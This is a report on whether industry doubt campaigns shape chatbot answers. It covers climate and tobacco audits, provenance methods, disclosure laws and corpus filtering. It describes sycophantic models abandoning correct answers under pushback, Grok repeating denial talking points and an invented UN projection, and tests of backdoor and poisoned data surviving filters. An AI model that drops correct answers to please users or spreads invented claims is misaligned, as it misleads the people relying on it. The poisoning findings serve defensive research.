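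Agreement with other datasets was the best predictor of whether an agent rated the altered data as high-risk, followed by statistical anomalies. Both checks are well suited to detecting a false copy of a well-known dataset. Comparing datasets would be much less useful for an obscure chemical if the manufacturer had produced all the data.

Checking for citations exposes a file that nobody has used before, but the Roundup review would have passed easily for most of its 25 years because real scientists had cited it hundreds of times.

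## What current models say on questions where industries spread doubt

In the largest test so far, on climate change, the leading models mostly gave the established answer to plain questions, but they did worse when the user disagreed or the question was more technical. If the decades of tobacco and fossil fuel industry text now online had strongly affected today's models, they would probably hedge when asked whether people are warming the planet or whether cigarettes cause cancer.

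### Climate answers before and after an objection

UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London presented that test at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers examined up to 33 leading models in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) reports that the models answered 90 per cent of neutral questions correctly.

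A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), breaks the results down by task. The best models scored 88 to 96 per cent on basic facts, but only 71 to 77 per cent on judging whether particular evidence supported a scientific claim. The second task is closer to the arguments of doubt campaigns, which often dispute what a piece of evidence proves.

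In another part of the study, the researchers repeatedly contradicted correct answers from 15 models. Every model gave up some of these answers and agreed with the user, and about 80 per cent of the concessions came after the first objection. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points in all 15, which suggests that the models also kept many correct answers.

This seems to conflict with Cheon, who found that small open models mostly held their position, or became firmer, when the user sounded sceptical. But Cheon's users expressed doubt while asking a question, whereas the UNESCO study's users rejected an answer they had already received. Cheon also tested much smaller models, and found that firmness on one subject did not carry over to another. With a strongly sceptical user, Llama asserted the consensus more when rebutting climate myths but less when rebutting vaccine myths.

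### The same seven questions from two users

The campaign group Global Witness tested whether a chatbot would change its climate answers to suit a user who had not mentioned the climate. Its *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) describes conversations with ChatGPT, Meta AI and xAI's Grok around the COP30 conference.

The researchers introduced themselves to each chatbot as either a sceptic or a conventional user. The sceptic disliked scientists, thought Covid-19 was not real and vaccines were dangerous, and trusted online influencers. The conventional user held the opposite views. Both asked the same seven questions, including whether to worry more about the climate or the economy, whom to trust on climate, and whether to support oil companies being at the conference. They also asked for social media posts that would attract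 attention.

According to The Nerve, all three chatbots gave the conventional user reasonably balanced and reliable information. Meta AI told the sceptic much the same. ChatGPT told the sceptic that scientists agree people are changing the climate. It recommended climate scientists, then added several well-known deniers, with warnings about their reliability.

Grok's answers changed the most. They described the climate crisis as uncertain, raised the possibility that somebody was manipulating the data, and recommended deniers as "climate truth-tellers". They also included a claim that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had projected a 15 per cent calorie shortfall by 2030 under net zero policies. Global Witness could not find this projection.

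The group published examples rather than scores, so its test shows that such answers occur but not how often. The sceptic was also an extreme case, because few people open a conversation by saying they don't like scientists. However, a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could gradually learn that a user holds such views.

### Faults that an accuracy score can miss

A fact-checker would catch the invented UN projection, but chatbots' answers have also shown subtler faults.

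One problem is false balance. When the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked several chatbots about climate change in 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini repeated the scientific consensus. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes Grok as saying that "extreme rhetoric on both sides muddies the water". Grok rejected both the claim that everyone will die and the claim that climate change is a hoax. Few scientists would defend either, but setting them side by side makes the established view look like a midpoint between two equally mistaken camps.

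Omissions are harder to notice because the reader has to know what is missing. In an earlier investigation, which its staff describe in the magazine D+C, Global Witness asked ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI about the climate and oil companies. It concluded that some of the chatbots did not adequately reflect the companies' part in causing climate change. How much a short answer should say about corporate responsibility is partly a matter of judgement, and a campaign group like Global Witness will expect more than an oil company would.

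An answer can also repeat an industry's framing while getting every fact right. *Big Tobacco May Be Influencing AI-Generated Content Online*, from the tobacco-control campaigners at Expose Tobacco, warns that models could have learned from industry-funded research, corporate statements and sponsored articles. Such text may be technically accurate but dwell on "reduced risk" and leave out harms. The warning is plausible, but the piece does not link any chatbot's answer to such a text.

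### Smoking, vaping and heated tobacco

There is much less evidence on tobacco. In one informal test, one person asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same ten questions, once each, and scored the 40 answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, framing and helpfulness. The questions covered vaping, nicotine pouches, heated tobacco, ways to quit and two common myths.

All four chatbots correctly said that vaping is safer than smoking. But the tester judged that 28 of the 40 answers contained at least one inaccuracy and that 35 were framed in a way that was at least slightly misleading. The most common faults made the newer products seem closer in risk to cigarettes than the tester thought the evidence supports. For example, seven of the eight answers on heated tobacco exaggerated how much is unknown.

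We would expect the opposite if the tobacco industry's current marketing had shaped the answers. Cigarette companies now sell many of these products, including the heated tobacco brand IQOS, and benefit if smokers believe that switching greatly reduces their risk. The tester flagged no answers for overselling the products. The hedging more likely comes from public health writing, much of which is cautious about vaping and heated tobacco.

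Whether the hedging counts as a fault depends on who scores it. Every answer about pouches included the phrase "safer, but not safe", which the tester marked down as a needless caveat. Many doctors would consider it sensible to tell a non-smoker this. The tester was not a tobacco researcher, had no second scorer, and used a standard of evidence that favoured switching. A scorer who gave more weight to the lack of long-term studies might have passed many of the same answers.

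Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines for Smoking Cessation*, gave three chatbots 12 common queries about quitting and compared the answers with official guidelines. The study tested practical advice, so a chatbot could do well on it while still hedging about whether smoking causes disease.

### Whether an old consensus protects an answer

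If honest text outweighs campaign text, models should do best where scientists settled the question long ago and wrote about it at length. Some of the results fit this. In the tobacco test, all four chatbots got full marks for accuracy and framing when asked whether nicotine is what makes cigarettes cause cancer. They did noticeably worse on heated tobacco, which is newer and has a much smaller literature.

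The climate results by language support the same conclusion. InternetUA reports that accuracy was above 88 per cent in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but 83.6 per cent in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4 per cent in Urdu and 78.3 per cent in Swahili. The science is the same in every language, so the amount of text available for training probably explains much of the gap. A model can get a fact wrong simply because it was trained on too little text about it, so the errors in Swahili weren't necessarily caused by campaigns.

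The question of whether vaping causes "popcorn lung", a rare disease of the small airways, is a counterexample. Many reliable pages explain that it does not, but one chatbot endorsed the myth, and the question had the lowest combined score of the ten. There were only four answers, so this could be chance.

None of these tests included a direct question about whether smoking causes lung cancer, and none compared old and new findings using equally difficult questions. An old, heavily documented consensus probably helps models answer correctly, but these results don't show by how much.

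### Explaining a bad answer without a campaign

A chatbot might give a falsely balanced answer because of what it learned in training, a page it has just retrieved, a tendency to agree with the user (which researchers call sycophancy), or a decision by its developer. The best evidence so far is for sycophancy, because in both the UNESCO and Global Witness tests the same chatbot gave better or worse answers depending on what the user had said. A model that answers correctly and then changes its answer to agree with the user has evidently learned the right answer.

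Sycophancy can look much like the work of a doubt campaign. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. In the sycophantic answer, the chatbot mentions "various theories" and calls the science "complex and still debated". The paper classes this as implicit agreement because the chatbot omits the consensus that there is no link. Someone who saw only the answer could easily blame anti-vaccine websites. Asking the same question neutrally would help separate the two explanations.

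Campaign text might still contribute to a sycophantic answer. When a model changes its answer to agree with a user, it may draw on objections from decades of industry writing. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it by checking whether the arguments models adopt when users push back match those in known campaign documents.

The developer's choices most likely explain Grok's change of tone. NCSE's *What We're Up Against* reports Dessler's speculation that xAI had specifically programmed Grok 3 to give a "both sides" response on whether climate change is an urgent threat. Earlier versions of Grok had repeated the consensus, as its competitors did, and the climate text on the web cannot have changed much between versions. xAI may also have trained Grok 3 on a different selection of that text, which would also be the developer's choice. Grok told a reporter that its answers had changed,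 but a chatbot's account of its own design is poor evidence.

Unless the tester records whether a model searched online, it is difficult to rule out that it did. Grok told Global Witness's sceptic that it had picked its "truth-tellers" by how often sceptics were amplifying them "right now", which suggests it was reading recent posts. In the tobacco test, the tester forgot to record which answers involved a web search.

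Models may also have a general preference that happens to suit an industry. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) describes a study of 28,800 prompts in which models were 7.5 times more likely to advise people to "stay the course" than to change, even when the existing course was bad for the climate. Such advice would suit an oil company, but a model that is generally cautious about change could give it without having been trained on anything the company wrote.

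This leaves less that training on campaign text could explain, at least on the basic facts of climate change. Models' correct answers to neutral questions suggest that honest text far outweighs industry text on those facts. These answers are little evidence of how models handle technical questions on which an industry wrote much of the literature.

### Tony Cox and the fine-particle question

In February 2023 Louis Anthony "Tony" Cox Jr, a risk analyst in Denver, asked ChatGPT whether PM2.5 causes lung cancer. PM2.5 is fine airborne particulate matter that scientists have linked to lung and heart disease. Cox has long questioned such links, and his past funders include Philip Morris USA. He has also worked for the American Petroleum Institute, according to The Guardian's *How a new AI tool could amplify doubt in pollution science* (2025), which drew on emails that a watchdog group obtained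 through public records requests.

ChatGPT replied that there was strong evidence that PM2.5 causes lung cancer. Cox asked whether this was "known with certainty", and whether measurement errors, modelling biases and other unmeasured causes could together explain the association. The chatbot still answered that the association was probably real. Cox later emailed colleagues that it had eventually conceded the point, "but it was a struggle to get there!"

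Cox then published a similar conversation with ChatGPT about PM2.5 and deaths, *Causal reasoning about epidemiological associations in conversational AI* (2023). ChatGPT's first answer is that the particles have a well-established effect of increasing the risk of death. After sustained questioning, its answer is that this is "not known with certainty" and that the causal nature of the association "remains uncertain". The American Chemistry Council, the main lobby group for American chemical companies, partly funded the paper. One of its reviewers was Steve Milloy, who had contributed to the petroleum institute's 1998 plan.

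Cox saw the exchange as an improvement in the chatbot's reasoning. A model that treats association as proof of causation is making a mistake. His critics reply that epidemiologists already know the difference and design their studies to account for it. Adam Finkel, a risk analyst at the University of Michigan, told The Guardian that Cox was "torturing the machine only along one set of preferences".

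The wording of the questions strongly influenced the answers. Hardly any finding about human health is known with certainty, so a chatbot that agrees a particular finding isn't known with certainty has conceded very little. But a reader who sees only the last answer may think the evidence has become weaker. Regulators don't need certainty to act, since the US Clean Air Act calls for standards with "an adequate margin of safety". Cox denies that he wants officials to wait for certainty and says he advocates acting on the best available information.

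In the emails, Cox also complained that ChatGPT did an excellent job of repeating the "party line" most common on the web. If he was right, decades of industry objections had not changed its first answer about PM2.5, and it hedged only after a determined expert pressed it. One chatbot from early 2023 is weak evidence about models in general, and when the newer models in the UNESCO test gave way, they usually did so at the first objection.

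### A reviewer paid for by the chemical industry

Cox then built his own tool with money from the chemistry council and described it in *An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning* (2023). The tool criticises the causal reasoning in papers on the health effects of an exposure and suggests changes. According to The Guardian, Cox asked the council for $75,000 for a paper on the project and $80,000 for a trial at the journal *Global Epidemiology*. He confirmed that the council had funded the work but did not confirm the amount.

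Cox's own summary for the council, *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a “Causal Research Assistant”*, says that too few people took part in the trial, which ended early. The council still expanded the project in September 2024 so the tool could review groups of related papers. It expanded the project again in April 2025 so the tool could check studies against a standard reporting checklist. The stated aim is to improve the analysis behind "product stewardship and regulatory decision making". By mid-2025 about 400 people had tried the tool, and authors could use it before submitting to *Risk Analysis*, a journal that Cox edits.

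Unlike the tobacco industry's seminars on "Good Epidemiology Practices", the project has an open sponsor. Cox says that he has acknowledged the council's support in every relevant publication and that the tool has "no positions to push". In practice, its neutrality depends on which papers people give it. If it reviews only studies that find harm, it will list weaknesses on only one side of the question, even if each review is fair. Finkel pointed out that someone could equally train a chatbot to look for cases where governments regulate too little.

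The tool could influence scientists without changing any other company's model. The published conversation might also change other companies' models, because it is in an open-access journal where crawlers can collect it. A model that trains on it would learn from an example in which a chatbot gives a firm answer and then withdraws it, though one such paper would probably have no measurable effect.

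### What the audits leave out

None of these audits traces a hedged answer to a particular campaign's text. They record chatbots' answers, and the same hedge could come from a ghostwritten review, an honest review, a sceptical user or an instruction from the developer. Waight and colleagues traced the influence of Chinese state media further by searching a training corpus for the government's wording and then training a model on it, neither of which the climate and tobacco audits did.

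They also leave out PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals used in non-stick and waterproof products), pesticides and alcohol. Glyphosate would make a good test, since lawyers have already made public Monsanto's emails about the Roundup review and a researcher could look for that review's conclusions in a model's answers. Chemicals whose makers have never had to release internal documents would be harder to test, because the researcher would not know which text to look for.

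## Tracing where training text comes from

To connect a hedged answer with a campaign, a researcher has to know where the text behind the answer came from. Provenance is a record of where a text came from, who wrote it, who paid for it and how it has been changed. Most training corpora keep only a small part of this record. Common Crawl stores each page's address, the time of capture and a hash (a short code computed from the content), but it has no field for a funder.

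A fuller record could hold these items:

| Item | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Which site served the text? | Who runs the site |
| Date | Did the text appear before or after scientists reached a consensus? | Whether the publisher gave a false date |
| Hash | Has the file changed since somebody computed the hash? | Whether the original was accurate |
| Digital signature | Who published this version? | Who paid the publisher or the author |
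| Author | Who takes responsibility for the text? | Who drafted it |
| Funder | Who has admitted paying for it? | Undisclosed payments, and the funder's influence on the content |
| Edit history | Which account changed what, and when? | Who employs the person behind the account |
| Retraction status | Has the journal withdrawn the paper? | Whether other papers are sound |

Software can easily collect the address, date and hash, but these reveal little about a doubt campaign. Suppose the journal that published the Roundup review in April 2000 had digitally signed the file. The signature would still be valid today and would prove that the journal published the text and that nobody had altered it since, but it would not prove that the review was right about cancer or show that Monsanto's staff had apparently helped to write it.

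### Hashes, snapshots and signed files

Changing a single letter in a file completely changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash if the hash function is modern. Comparing hashes therefore almost always detects tampering, as long as somebody computed the original hash beforehand. Six of the image collections that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted this defence.

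Live web pages change all the time, so a hash is less useful for them, but a developer can save a fixed snapshot of the web, hash it and train later models on the same copy. A new owner of an old domain could not then change what those models learn from it. But if a Wikipedia page contained a false edit when the developer saved it, the hash will only show that the edit hasn't changed since.

An edit history is more useful in that case. A developer could use only text that had stood for a month, which would exclude most vandalism. This filter would not help with text that established editors defend, such as the citation of the Roundup review. The rejected note about ghostwriting survived only in that article's edit history.

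Content credentials are signed records attached to a file that show who made it and how they edited it. Their designers intended them mainly for images, audio and video. Software that extracts plain text from a web page would usually discard a credential stored outside the text, so developers would have to check it before extraction. Researchers have published little on how well credentials would work in a text corpus.

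Some AI companies are adding marks to the text their models write. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic will put a watermark, invisible to readers, in text from future Claude models, and plans to offer users a way to detect it. OpenAI is embedding "provenance signals". Such a mark could help a developer recognise mass-produced pages, but it identifies the model and not the customer, and many honest writers use the same models. Pages written by people or by models that don't add watermarks would be unmarked.

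### Documenting datasets by hand

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators, sources and licences. In 2023 it reported that popular hosting sites had left out the licence for more than 70 per cent of datasets, and that more than half of the licences they gave were wrong. Records for ordinary web pages are likely to be worse, because these were packaged datasets, many of them for post-training, whose makers generally wanted credit.

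This kind of audit can show that a dataset contains pages from a particular site or answers written by another company's model, but not who paid for each document. People can check 1,800 datasets by hand, but not the billions of pages in a web corpus.

### Training with source labels attached

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method, MeCo, that puts each document's web address in front of its text during pretraining. For the last 10 per cent of training, the researchers left the addresses out so that the finished model would also work without them. MeCo improved models of four sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

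*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens, with web addresses attached to the text, matched the average score over nine tasks of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for a document's quality or topic did not speed up training.

Both papers measured general ability, not resistance to misleading text. But the MeCo researchers also replaced the addresses with hashes, which don't show what kind of site a page came from. They concluded from this and a test with topic labels that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

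If ten front groups share one funder, address labels would show them as ten sources, whereas a funder label could mark them as one. The model might then give less weight to their agreement. Neither paper tested this, but researchers could do so by adding funder labels to some of the campaign papers in the invented-chemicals experiment.

### Matching an answer to training text

A researcher can also start from a model's answer and search for its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the Olmo models, whose training data is public. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the corpus, and ranks the documents that contain them. To search trillions of tokens quickly, it uses an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. It can then look up a phrase much as a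 person looks up a word in a dictionary.

OLMoTrace has trouble when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. The score was 100 per cent if the true source always ranked first, and 50 per cent if it always ranked second. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a rival method, but it beat the rival on passages of 7 tokens. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents share.

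Paraphrasing probably has the same effect on prose. A falsely balanced answer about smoking might say that "the relationship is complex", a phrase found on many pages unrelated to tobacco. OLMoTrace should work better on a slogan or press release that the model has copied. Even then, a match shows only that the text was in the corpus, and the model might have given the same answer without it.

Outsiders cannot run such a search for ChatGPT or Claude, whose training data is secret.

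### What the EU makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says they must name the large public datasets they used. For pages they crawled themselves, they must list the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content. They don't have to list individual works, give the exact mix of sources or describe the pages a chatbot retrieves when it answers.

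A complete list of domains could expose some campaigns, because a researcher could check it for known front groups. Most websites are small, so the top 10 per cent of domains would probably include many think tanks and the larger sites in a spam network. The list would not help identify a ghostwritten paper, because it would show only the journal publisher's domain. It also need not cover pages that the developer obtained through Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset.

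So far developers have disclosed much less than this. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which version. If a developer named the version, a researcher could check whether it included a campaign's pages, though not whether the developer's filters had kept them.

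In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out 242 checks for grading these summaries. In January 2026 they found only five to grade, none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades summaries by the same method, and by early December its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Apertus, a group of open Swiss models, an A and an A+. The grades reflect how well a summary serves people such as copyright holders, so even a summary with top marks might not reveal a doubt campaign.

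The size figures are vague too. Maynard, who compiles data on the summaries, notes that Grok 4.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters are both in the top band, "more than 10 trillion tokens".

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law, and contacted developers that had not published a summary. This pressure may produce fuller summaries. But the AI Office does not check whether a developer used a particular work, and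 models released before August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027.

### California's AB 2013

California's training data disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary", covering twelve topics, of the datasets behind a generative AI system (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). It does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad descriptions without details of specific datasets (PYMNTS, *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute*, 2026).

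IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains that xAI sued to block even this much disclosure, arguing that the law violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. On 18 November 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to reverse that decision, and the court had not ruled by 28 November. The Knight Institute argues in a brief for the case, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that the public needs more transparency about these systems.

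Researchers at Stanford argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that data transparency policies often fall short of their aims. Neither law was written to expose doubt campaigns, and neither is likely to do so. To expose these campaigns, researchers would need a searchable list of the documents a developer trained on and a separate way to find out who paid for each document.

### Adding retraction and funding records

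Most journal papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier that a developer could use to look them up in outside databases such as Retraction Watch's public one, which lists tens of thousands of retracted papers. The developer could then add "RETRACTED:" to the start of every copy of a retracted paper it found. Thelwall's tests suggest that this would help, since models usually recognised a retraction when the title included that word and usually missed it otherwise. But the models were given the marked papers as input in those tests, and a label might have less effect in training.

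The label would also miss copies without a DOI and the many pages that repeat a retracted paper's conclusion.

Funding records are harder to assemble because journals publish them in different forms, if at all. In *INDRA*, Akselrad and Proctor (2026) describe a tool called Transparency that collects competing-interest statements from databases such as PubMed Central and combines them with internal industry documents. They used it to study research on whether the weedkiller paraquat causes Parkinson's disease.

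Two papers show what the combination adds. Scientists at the consulting firm Exponent published one in 2005, with funding from the pesticide trade group CropLife America. A search of published funding notes could find that connection. The other, a 2010 paper by Sir Colin Berry, questioned the evidence for a link. According to a confidential slide deck from 2009, paraquat's manufacturer, Syngenta, had consulted scientists under the guidance of Berry and a colleague, and a publication with their conclusions would follow in 2010. Akselrad and Proctor say Berry did not disclose this work, so a database of published disclosures would not have shown his connection to Syngenta.

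A scientist's past clients are also weak evidence about any single paper, since someone who once worked for a manufacturer can still be right. A fair database would have to cover both sides of a dispute. It would include Proctor, for example, who discloses that he testifies for plaintiffs suing cigarette makers.

### INDRA and the gullibility problem

Transparency is part of INDRA, a Stanford research platform for querying tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industry archives. It runs on Anthropic's Claude. Akselrad and Proctor write that ordinary chatbots cannot open the Industry Documents Library at UCSF, one of the main collections. A chatbot may therefore have easier access to what an industry published than to the internal papers that contradict it.

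The user chooses up to 500,000 tokens of documents at a time, and the model cannot search the web for more. It must cite a document for each factual claim. Tags mark any statement that draws on the model's training, interprets the documents or adopts a viewpoint the user asked for. Another tag marks quotations from studies that disclose industry funding. A separate script that uses no language model checks every quotation against the scanned text and removes invented ones before the user sees the answer. It also tags claims it cannot find in the documents, so the tags do not depend on the model's own account of its sources.

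The developers compared INDRA with Claude Sonnet 5 working alone, giving both the same documents. INDRA invented none of its 3,643 quotations, while Sonnet 5 produced a handful that appeared in no document. INDRA credited 0.5 to 0.6 per cent of real quotations to the wrong document. Sonnet 5's rate was 5.1 per cent with a light load of documents and 9.2 per cent with a heavy one. These results do not show whether INDRA's conclusions are sound.

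A model can cite a document correctly and still treat a dishonest claim in it as true. Akselrad and Proctor call this the "gullibility (or mafia) problem". INDRA correctly interprets "it would be a shame if something were to happen to Jonny's car" as a threat, but it may take a cigarette company's private memo literally when the memo describes smoking as a custom for adults only. By the 1970s the companies were beginning to realise that their papers might become public, and they told staff to write carefully.

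In one test, INDRA processed extracts from more than a hundred Exxon employee magazines. According to its output, Exxon regarded climate as "an actively debated but taken-seriously physical phenomenon". Yet a 1997 issue of one such magazine had called the link between fossil fuels and global warming "only a belief". Akselrad and Proctor say a model is especially likely to make this mistake when users tell it to remain unbiased.

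They do not report how often this happens, and INDRA sometimes does better. In a sample answer about glyphosate, it described a chart from a plaintiffs' trial exhibit as one side's argument, not a neutral comparison. But the Exxon example suggests that labelling a text with its source may not be enough, because the model also has to learn how reliable that source is on that subject.

### Four tactics against the same methods

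Researchers have not tested all these methods on the same campaign, so the ratings below are inferences from how each method works and from the cases described so far.

| Method | Spam sites | Front groups | Ghostwritten papers | Edits to trusted sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and fixed snapshots | No help | No help | No help | Catch changes made after the snapshot |
| Signatures and content credentials | Could link sites that share a signer | Confirm the group's name, not its funder | Confirm the journal, not the drafter | Could identify an account, not its employer |
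| Source labels in training | Group pages by site | Group organisations only if the funder is known | Little help with address labels | Little help with address labels |
| OLMoTrace | Good for copied text | Useful for repeated slogans | Weak if the model paraphrases | Good for copied text |
| EU and California summaries | Some help if developers list domains | Some help if developers list domains | No help | No help |
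| Funding records | Little help | Only if the group names its donors | Only if someone discloses the payment | No help |
| Retraction records | No help | No help | Only after a retraction | No help |
| INDRA's archives | Little help | Strong once internal papers are public | Strong once internal papers are public | Little help |

Spam networks are the easiest to trace because their sites tend to share text, owners or creation dates. The fake local news sites in the American midterms, for example, shared a registration date. Once investigators know a network's addresses, a developer can remove its pages from a corpus or exclude the sites from retrieval.

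Wikipedia also keeps a public record of edits, although an account name seldom reveals the editor's employer. The developer has to save the edit history along with the article, since plain text extracted from the page does not include it.

Front groups are harder to trace because records often omit the most important detail, the donor's name, as they do for most of the contributions to American climate groups. A developer could label the source of such money "unknown", but many honest charities that keep their donors private would get the same label.

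Ghostwritten papers are the hardest to trace, and can pass even the citation check in the audit that Gyevnár and colleagues gave AI agents. If a developer had checked its corpus against every available database in 2016, the Roundup review would have appeared as a peer-reviewed paper by three outside scientists, with no retraction. The Monsanto emails became public in 2017. A developer with a record for each document could then have found the copies in its corpus and labelled them before training its next model, without waiting eight years for the journal to retract the paper.

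## Filtering, reweighting and correcting during training

A developer who doesn't know who paid for a document can still judge it by its web address, wording or claims. If campaign text gets into the corpus anyway, the developer can try to correct the model afterwards, or at least test it for damage.

### Blocking sites and subjects

A blocklist of web addresses takes almost no effort to apply, and it removes everything a listed site has published, however well written. But someone has to identify the site first, and the same text may appear elsewhere. The exclusion list that GDI tried on search results had the same weaknesses.

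Filtering by subject is more thorough. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strict filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms, 8.42 per cent of the total. For the final stage of training, they also tried a gentler version, in which a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

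The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering left the models with little knowledge of the dangerous subject, but they did as well as an unfiltered model on everything else. It also made it harder to restore that knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens about the subject.

Removing text can therefore have a lasting effect on a model's knowledge. But a filter that selects by subject doesn't separate true claims from false ones, so removing everything about a pesticide would remove the independent studies along with the manufacturer's. The model would then depend on whatever pages it retrieved for information about the pesticide. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt.

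They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. If they are right, filtering might keep a model from learning a claim about one beryllium study, but not from learning a habit of calling findings unsettled, which is more like a tendency and could come from many sources besides the campaign.

Filtering whole documents can also discard a lot of good text, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out. The alternative is to filter individual tokens. *DETER* (2026) cites findings by Rathi and Radford that this works better as models get larger and tolerates some labelling errors. It could filter a false claim out of an otherwise sound article, provided the claim could be found.

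### Quality filters reward good style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, keeping the information and changing only the presentation. Three quality classifiers gave the new versions higher average scores, and 5 to 7 per cent of the pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted. With one of the classifiers, FineWeb-Edu, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers compared.

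*Anti-AI in the Wild* (November 2026) tested filters on deliberately corrupted text. The DCLM classifier rated 42.6 per cent of the text from Poison Fountain, a source of corrupted material for AI crawlers, as good enough to keep, compared with only 11.2 per cent of ordinary English pages from the raw crawl. The paper also compared three published sets of poisoned data with their clean versions, and the share that survived filtering never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. These sets contained backdoors and similar attacks, not misleading science articles, but there is no reason to expect the filters to reject misleading articles more often.

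Graf and colleagues added a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia to a saved web page. The page still passed the quality filter, with a score almost 300 times the threshold for its topic. They then had a language model revise such comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters. The revised comments did not survive filtering significantly more often, probably because survival depends mostly on the rest of the page.

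Developers don't design these filters to catch misinformation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection of other specific harms to future work.

Developers may also filter less in future. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that large enough models, trained for long enough, predicted text better after learning from unfiltered web pages than from any of five filtered versions. They estimate that this would hold for all of Common Crawl at about 10³⁰ computing operations, 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Quality filters are therefore likely to remain in use for some time.

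Mohri and colleagues also ran a small check of how much false text Common Crawl contains. They looked for pages relevant to exam questions in four subjects, including medical genetics and astronomy. Pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. That is encouraging, but nobody funds campaigns to dispute most exam answers. Mohri and colleagues accept that false text could do harm if it looked just like high-quality text.

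### Duplicates and rewritten pages

Removing near-duplicates is a stronger defence against bulk text. Suppose a campaign gets 1,000 websites to reprint one press release, and 100 different honest articles cover the same subject. The campaign's share of the documents is:

Before deduplication: 1,000 / (1,000 + 100) ≈ 91 per cent

After deduplication: 1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1 per cent

If the campaign had worded all 1,000 versions differently, the deduplication software could keep every one. Deduplication also removes legitimate repetition, such as a health agency's warning that many hospitals have reprinted.

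Rewriting web pages in cleaner prose also changes the wording of planted text. Graf and colleagues tested rewriting by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase at least 250 documents of each kind, one paragraph at a time.

| Planted text | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| The user's own question, repeated after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A trigger phrase for harmful answers | 6.7% |
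| The harmful answers themselves | 70.0% |
| Claims that one brand or company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting defends well against backdoors because it destroys most triggers, but about two thirds of the plain claims survived. It could even help a doubt campaign. The rewriting prompt asked for Wikipedia-style English, which raised quality scores in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's test, so a filter applied after rewriting might accept a page it would otherwise have rejected. Rewriting also removes the exact wording that a tool such as OLMoTrace needs to trace a claim to its source.

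### Looking for coordination between sites

A group of sites can look suspicious even if every page looks normal. The fake local news sites, for example, shared a registration date. A developer could search a corpus for similar signs, including shared owners, shared passages and sudden bursts of pages about one product.

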